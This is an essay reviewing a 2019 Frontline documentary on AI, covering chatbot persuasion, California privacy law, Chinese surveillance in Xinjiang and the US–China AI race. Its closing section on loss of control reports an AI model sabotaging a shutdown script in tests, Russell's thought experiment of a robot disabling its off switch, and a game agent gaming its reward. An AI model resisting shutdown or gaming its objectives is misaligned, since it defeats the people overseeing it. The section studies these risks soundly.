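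All these researchers paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot for several minutes. Suspicion also makes chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read that it was biased against their side, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning gave some protection.

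### California's privacy law

Mactaggart took an interest in privacy after a Google engineer told him in 2015 that he would be "horrified" by how much the company knew. He spent $4 million of his own money on a ballot initiative and collected over 600,000 signatures, more than the 500,000 he needed. Polls showed 80% support for the initiative, and he offered to withdraw it if the state legislature passed a privacy law by his deadline. It did so in June 2018, with no votes against.

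Since January 2020, Californians have been able to ask a company what it has collected about them, have most of it deleted and forbid its sale. They can also set their browser to tell every website they visit not to sell their data. The film mentions a right to sue but not that this right covers only certain data breaches. People depend on the state of California to enforce the rest of the law.

In 2020, voters passed a second initiative from Mactaggart. It created a privacy agency and extended the right of refusal to data that companies share for targeted advertising without selling it. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's accusation that it had ignored browser signals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use one state website to tell all registered data brokers to delete their records. This is much easier than writing to hundreds of companies,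 but it only helps people who know about the website.

The narrator warns that lobbyists want a weaker national privacy law to override California's. Republicans in Congress have since proposed the SECURE Data Act, which would replace the laws of 22 states, as IANS (2026) reported in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*. Supporters say a single set of rules would help small businesses, and critics say the bill is weaker than California's law. At a hearing in June 2026, the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie defended the bill by saying, "We're competing with China to innovate."

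Bankruptcy is another test of these protections. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The following month TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). In December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million, still subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). It said the buyer would receive user data, except data from users under 18. People may tell a companion things they would not type into a search engine, so these chats are probably closer to Zuboff's "private human experience" than Google's early search logs were.

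### Cameras and social credit in China

The film's account of surveillance in China starts with jaywalkers in Shenzhen. Cameras identify them by their faces, and the authorities display them on a public screen and can fine them instantly. The technology was less reliable than this suggests. In November 2018 a similar system in Ningbo wrongly identified Dong Mingzhu, the head of an appliance company, as a jaywalker after a camera picked up her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Mozur, one of the film's experts, had reported that year that Chinese surveillance was more of a patchwork than an all-seeing network.

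The narrator cites a projection of over 600 million cameras in China by 2020, which was probably somewhat high. Late in 2019 the research firm IHS Markit expected about a billion cameras worldwide by the end of 2021, with slightly more than half in China. It also found that the United States had nearly as many cameras per person as China in 2018. The number of cameras is therefore a poor measure of repression, and it matters more whether the police can connect them and a court can stop the police.

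The film's account of social credit is muddled. The narrator describes a score that brings bus fare discounts if it is high and a travel ban if it is low. Xiao Qiang then says that "there is no final system being implemented", and that he is judging from experiments. Some cities did score residents, including Rongcheng, on the east coast, where everyone started with 1,000 points. But Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, had been explaining since 2017 that there was no national score. Travel bans came from blacklists, mainly of people who had not paid debts after losing in court.

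Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German research institute on China, found in 2021 that the social credit system mostly regulated companies and used little advanced technology. The government's 2025 plan for the system still did not introduce a single score for each citizen. The narrator's claim that the schemes are popular has better support. In a 2018 survey of about 2,200 Chinese internet users, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80% approved of them, although some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the government.

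### Xinjiang and Megvii

The film is most accurate on Xinjiang, and later evidence has made its account look restrained. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published six months before the broadcast, examined a phone app that connects police to the region's central surveillance database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

Officers use the app to record details as small as a person's exact height and the colour of their car. The platform combines these with data from checkpoints, some of which secretly read identifying codes from people's phones. It flags people for using too much electricity, having WhatsApp, leaving their home area without permission or being related to someone with a new phone number. The app's code also lists avoiding the front door as suspicious. Officers then investigate the people flagged. When someone is flagged at a checkpoint, the app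 can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

The film calls this an AI system that the government says can predict terrorism. But many of the checks in the app are simple rules, such as one that tells officials to find out why a driver isn't the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch did not have access to the central database, so more advanced software may have been running there. Even so, the system depended heavily on large numbers of officials who visited homes, asked questions and filled in forms.

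Less than three weeks after the broadcast, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police documents showing how the platform's flags led to detention. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uighurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The government said in late 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but by its own figures prosecutors in Xinjiang had charged more than 500,000 people since 2017. Many are serving long sentences.

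In October 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted eight Chinese technology companies over Xinjiang, including Megvii, one of Kai-Fu Lee's investments. Megvii called this "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology". Lee told Frontline that he had reduced his stake and did not speak for the company. Asked about social control, he said every government would be tempted to go too far, which is true but avoids the question about the Chinese government.

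Megvii had one legitimate complaint, which the film leaves out. Human Rights Watch first reported that the police app used Megvii's software, but corrected this after finding that the code did not work and that the company seemed not to have collaborated. Human Rights Watch stood by the rest of its findings, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*. The correction doesn't clear Megvii of everything. In December 2020 the surveillance research firm IPVM published a 2018 test report in which Megvii's software, running on Huawei equipment, passed a test for a "Uighur alarm" that would alert police to a person's ethnicity. Megvii said that its products were not designed to identify ethnic groups.

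### Exports and recent developments

Turkel warns that China is selling its methods to other governments, and Webb counts 58 countries "starting to plug into" China's vision of AI. Mozur is more cautious, saying that most of what China was selling was ordinary cameras with police officers watching the screens, often as part of a larger deal for a dam or other construction. His newspaper had reported that Ecuador's system had 4,300 cameras and sent footage to the domestic intelligence agency as well as the police.

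Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found in September 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. About half of advanced democracies used such technology, so buying it does not prove that a government is copying Xinjiang. Martin Beraja and three other economists later found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, and that they bought more in years of unrest.

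In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies had for years helped design and equip China's police surveillance, and that a former IBM partner had developed software used in Xinjiang. The film misses this connection because it treats American companies and the Chinese state separately.

Thompson suggests near the end of the film that technology may serve authoritarian governments better than democratic ones. In the 2023 paper *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and his colleagues found some support for this within China. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after protests, and places that had bought it later had fewer protests than expected given their circumstances.

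China has since restricted companies more than the police. Under rules in force since June 2025, a business can't make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. The state has begun to use language models. In October 2025, OpenAI banned a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uighurs. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that December that Chinese authorities were using AI in policing, courts and prisons, and developing models that could monitor what people write in Uighur and Tibetan.

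## The US–China race and the risk of losing control of AI

The film introduces the US–China contest in its first part and returns to it at the end. Paul Mozur calls the AlphaGo match "the Sputnik moment" for the Chinese government, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race in 1957. According to the narrator, Xi Jinping then announced a plan to catch up with the United States in AI by 2025 and lead the world by 2030.

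### China's plan

The footage of Xi predates the AI plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Both sentences he speaks on screen match his *Work Together to Build the Silk Road Economic Belt* (2017), a speech he gave on 14 May at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and lending abroad. Xi was talking about the Belt and Road when he said that the beginning is the most difficult part. In the other sentence, he was calling for more international cooperation on AI, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

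The dates are also slightly off. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which China's State Council issued in 2017, set 2020 as the year for Chinese AI to catch up, or be "in step with globally advanced levels". It called for some technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over a trillion yuan. The 2025 goal was vague enough that China could have claimed to meet it with facial recognition alone.

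AlphaGo plausibly played a part in this, but its role is easy to exaggerate. The plan builds on a three-year AI programme that China published in May 2016, two months after the match, so officials had probably started work before Lee Sedol lost. In 2025 the government added an "AI Plus" plan, which is more about using AI than inventing it. Its target for 2030, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an adoption rate above 90% for AI agents and smart devices.

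### Data, chips and research

Kai-Fu Lee argues in the film that data will determine who wins the race, and says that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". He says China has three to four times as many users as the United States, ten times as many food deliveries, 50 times as many mobile payments and 300 times as many shared bicycle rides. He estimates that China has "maybe 10 times more data" overall and thinks this matters more than how brilliant the researchers are.

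Others shared Lee's view that China would win. According to a profile of him in The Wire China, Chinese start-ups received nearly half of the world's AI funding in 2017, and before ChatGPT it "really did appear" China might dominate.

Lee's argument works best for products like the loan app, where a lender learns from its own borrowers. It is weaker for the general-purpose models that came next, because data from bicycle sensors can improve a bicycle service but can't train a program to write or reason. Language models were trained mostly on web pages, books and computer code, which American companies could collect as easily as Chinese ones.

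More data also brings diminishing returns. In January 2020, two months after the broadcast, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's prediction error falls as its training data grows. The error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.095, provided the network was large enough to use it. Ten times the data therefore cut the error by only about 20%. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each word or word fragment, so ten times the data also requires at least ten times the computing. A country with the data advantage Lee described but no extra chips could not have used the additional data.

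The story of AlphaGo already contained a warning. In October 2017 DeepMind described a new version, AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games and beat the version that had played in Seoul by 100 games to none. It generated all its data by playing against itself, which required computing power and a better method.

Research also mattered more than Lee expected. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he argued that the age of discovery in AI was giving way to an age of implementation, in which hard-working entrepreneurs with plenty of data would beat elite scientists. But in 2017 researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT and its rivals use.

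The State Council understood the problem better than Lee did. In its plan, it counted "massive data resources" among China's advantages but admitted that the country lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. The film mentions the problem only once, when the narrator says that Chinese companies are having trouble getting American technology.

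### Lee as witness and investor

Lee has a financial interest in most of what he describes. The film is fairly open about this. It shows him counting his billion-dollar companies on a wall, and the narrator calls him a scientist and businessman. But his first caption reads only "AI scientist", and the film discloses his stake in just one of the three Chinese start-ups it features, Megvii. His firm, Sinovation, had also backed the other two, Momenta and Smart Finance, so the film illustrates his case for China's rise with companies from his own portfolio.

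He is more credible on jobs, where he speaks against his own interest. He tells Frontline that seven or eight of his roughly 40 AI investments will clearly displace workers. Nobody in the film questions his claims about data the way Jerry Kaplan questions his claims about jobs.

### Two technology blocs

Nicholas Thompson worries in the film that the world will split into a Chinese and an American technology sector, and that other countries will have to choose, as they did in the Cold War. Amy Webb thinks this is already happening. She says China is building shared networks, phones and infrastructure with 58 countries, and she calls this a "Bamboo Curtain".

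The film's main example is Huawei, the Chinese company that led the world in 5G network equipment. Canadian police arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, over the company's business with Iran. American officials feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says that America cannot crush the company and "doesn't represent the world". Orville Schell gives the best answer to Ren, saying that Huawei may never have taken an order from the Communist Party but everybody knows how it would respond to one.

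Countries did split to some extent over network equipment. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, while many countries in Africa and the Middle East kept buying from the company. But 5G was hardly the "backbone for the age of AI" that the narrator calls it, because most AI runs in data centres and a chatbot works well over an older connection. Huawei matters to AI now mainly because it designs the chips that China hopes will replace Nvidia's.

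The United States and China use each other's AI technology, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had little technology in common during the Cold War. China still depends on American chips, some of them obtained illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. American companies have also increasingly adopted Chinese models.

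### The gap in late 2026

Chinese models are between four and eight months behind American ones. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, has been American. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026. The gap looks smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that they have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January.

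Other reports give the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a small percentage, which makes the race sound nearly over but is compatible with a lag of several months. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, put the gap at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. On Epoch's index, four months amounted to 8 points when the best American model scored 174, a difference of less than 5%.

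Forecasts differ on whether China will close the gap with the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that keep replacing each other at the top. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests China's lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Lee told Reuters in March 2025 that China had gone from six to nine months behind in everything to about three months behind in some core technologies, an estimate that was probably too generous to China.

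On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), published by the news site The Record, reports that startups and large corporations choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It adds that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and that neither company has paid any Chinese developer.

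The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wrote the report with the House's China committee, compares this with Huawei, whose equipment Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly right. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, so Beijing can't switch them off or easily read the data. DoorDash thinks it would need six months to replace one model that is built into a larger system, which is inconvenient but much less work than rebuilding a phone network. The committee is more convincing about hidden behaviour, because a company can't tell everything a model will do by inspecting its weights.

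It also says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, Lee was right that data would help China, but the most useful data came from American models.

### What the film leaves out

A newsreader asks in the film's first minutes whether machines can overtake human intelligence, but the film never returns to the question. Shortly before Lee's job forecast, the narrator says that Lee "dispenses with one common fear", and Lee tells a San Francisco audience that it is a "myth" that we will wake up one day "enslaved or forced to plug our brains to the AI". Nobody replies to this, and Yoshua Bengio later says that AIs are "tools, and they will serve the people who control those tools".

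Researchers worried about loss of control were making a different argument from the one Lee dismissed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* four weeks before the broadcast. The book warns about machines that pursue slightly wrong goals given to them by people, rather than machines that hate people or want power.

One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. It should therefore disable the switch, as it should whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero. Nobody has to program the robot to protect itself, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

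Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. If it estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 2. Letting the owner stop it whenever the action is bad raises the expected value to 6, so the machine has a reason not to disable its off switch. This works only while the machine remains unsure and the owner is a good judge, and nobody had shown how to build it into a large neural network.

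Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, disagreed. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution and that machines have no reason to acquire it. This is a good response to the fear of power-hungry machines in Hollywood films, but it doesn't address the coffee robot, which has no urge to dominate.

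The film contains most of what it needed to explain this. Lee describes AI as a way to "maximize an objective function", and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, warns that whoever controls an algorithm may not share its users' goals. The film could also have compared its Breakout example with a similar program that OpenAI trained in 2016 on a boat-racing game, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The same kind of learning produced the tunnel in Breakout, but Frontline showed only the tunnel, which pleased the program's makers.

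Many machine learning researchers shared this concern. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### Bengio and Lee since 2019

Bengio already knew the argument, since his endorsement of *Human Compatible* describes "increasingly intelligent machines that do what we ask but not what we really intend". In the film, he ends by saying we can't "just race ahead without thinking about the potential outcomes", but it isn't clear whether Frontline asked him about any risk worse than a threat to democracy.

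ChatGPT made the risk seem more urgent to Yoshua Bengio. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he used to expect human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it possible within two decades or even a few years. His essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, published that May, described autonomous systems that could be "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He says in the film that AIs are tools, and he now works to keep them that way. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI with no goals of its own, which would answer questions and check what other systems do.

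Lee's view has changed much less. In *AI 2041* (2021), written with the novelist Chen Qiufan, he thought human-level general intelligence was unlikely by 2041 because it would take several more breakthroughs as large as deep learning. He was far more worried about autonomous weapons, which he called the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms. In 2023 he founded 01.AI to build large language models. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to a profile published with his recorded talk *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025). He therefore has a greater financial interest in whether AI is dangerous than he did when he called the danger a myth.

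Researchers now have some experimental evidence about Russell's off switch. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down the computer before it finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind found in a similar test that clearer instructions removed the behaviour, and concluded that the model had misjudged its priorities and was not trying to survive. They may well be right, but Russell's robot also resists shutdown without trying to survive.

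### Present harms and a shared danger

The best defence of the film is that its victims are real. When Russell was writing about a hypothetical robot, police in Xinjiang were detaining people flagged by a computer system. On the day of the broadcast, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, one of the most advanced language models of its time, whose stories often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Talk of extinction can also benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from what they are doing now. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, wrote in 2023 that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) takes a similar view and traces some of the industry's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics.

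A film about a race to build AI should also ask whether the winner would be safe. If nobody can reliably control a very capable system, it makes little difference which country builds it first. Racing also makes the problem harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can improve its chance of winning by skipping safety work. In the model, teams skip more when they are close together and when they would hate to see a rival win. An American company seven months ahead could spend at most seven months on extra safety work before losing its lead. Some people conclude that the United States should extend its lead so that it has time for safety work, but a longer lead helps only if the country uses the time that way.

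Other documentaries did cover the risk of losing control of AI. In Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Elon Musk warned of an "immortal dictator", and he paid for people to stream the film free for a weekend. Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman*, which appeared within weeks of Frontline's film, includes an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever expected the future to be good for AIs whatever happened and hoped it would be good for humans too. In Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc* (2026), Roher, who is about to become a father, asks pessimists and company heads what sort of world his child will live in. None of these films explains China or factory automation as well as Frontline does.

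Frontline's emphasis was reasonable in 2019, but the film should not have let an investor dismiss the risk of losing control of AI in two sentences when it also featured Bengio, who took that risk seriously.

### Guardrails

The United States and China have since begun to voice concern about increasingly powerful AI models but have kept racing to build them, as Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reported in September. That month the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios.

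Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement included this agreement. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower written promise that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

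The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.
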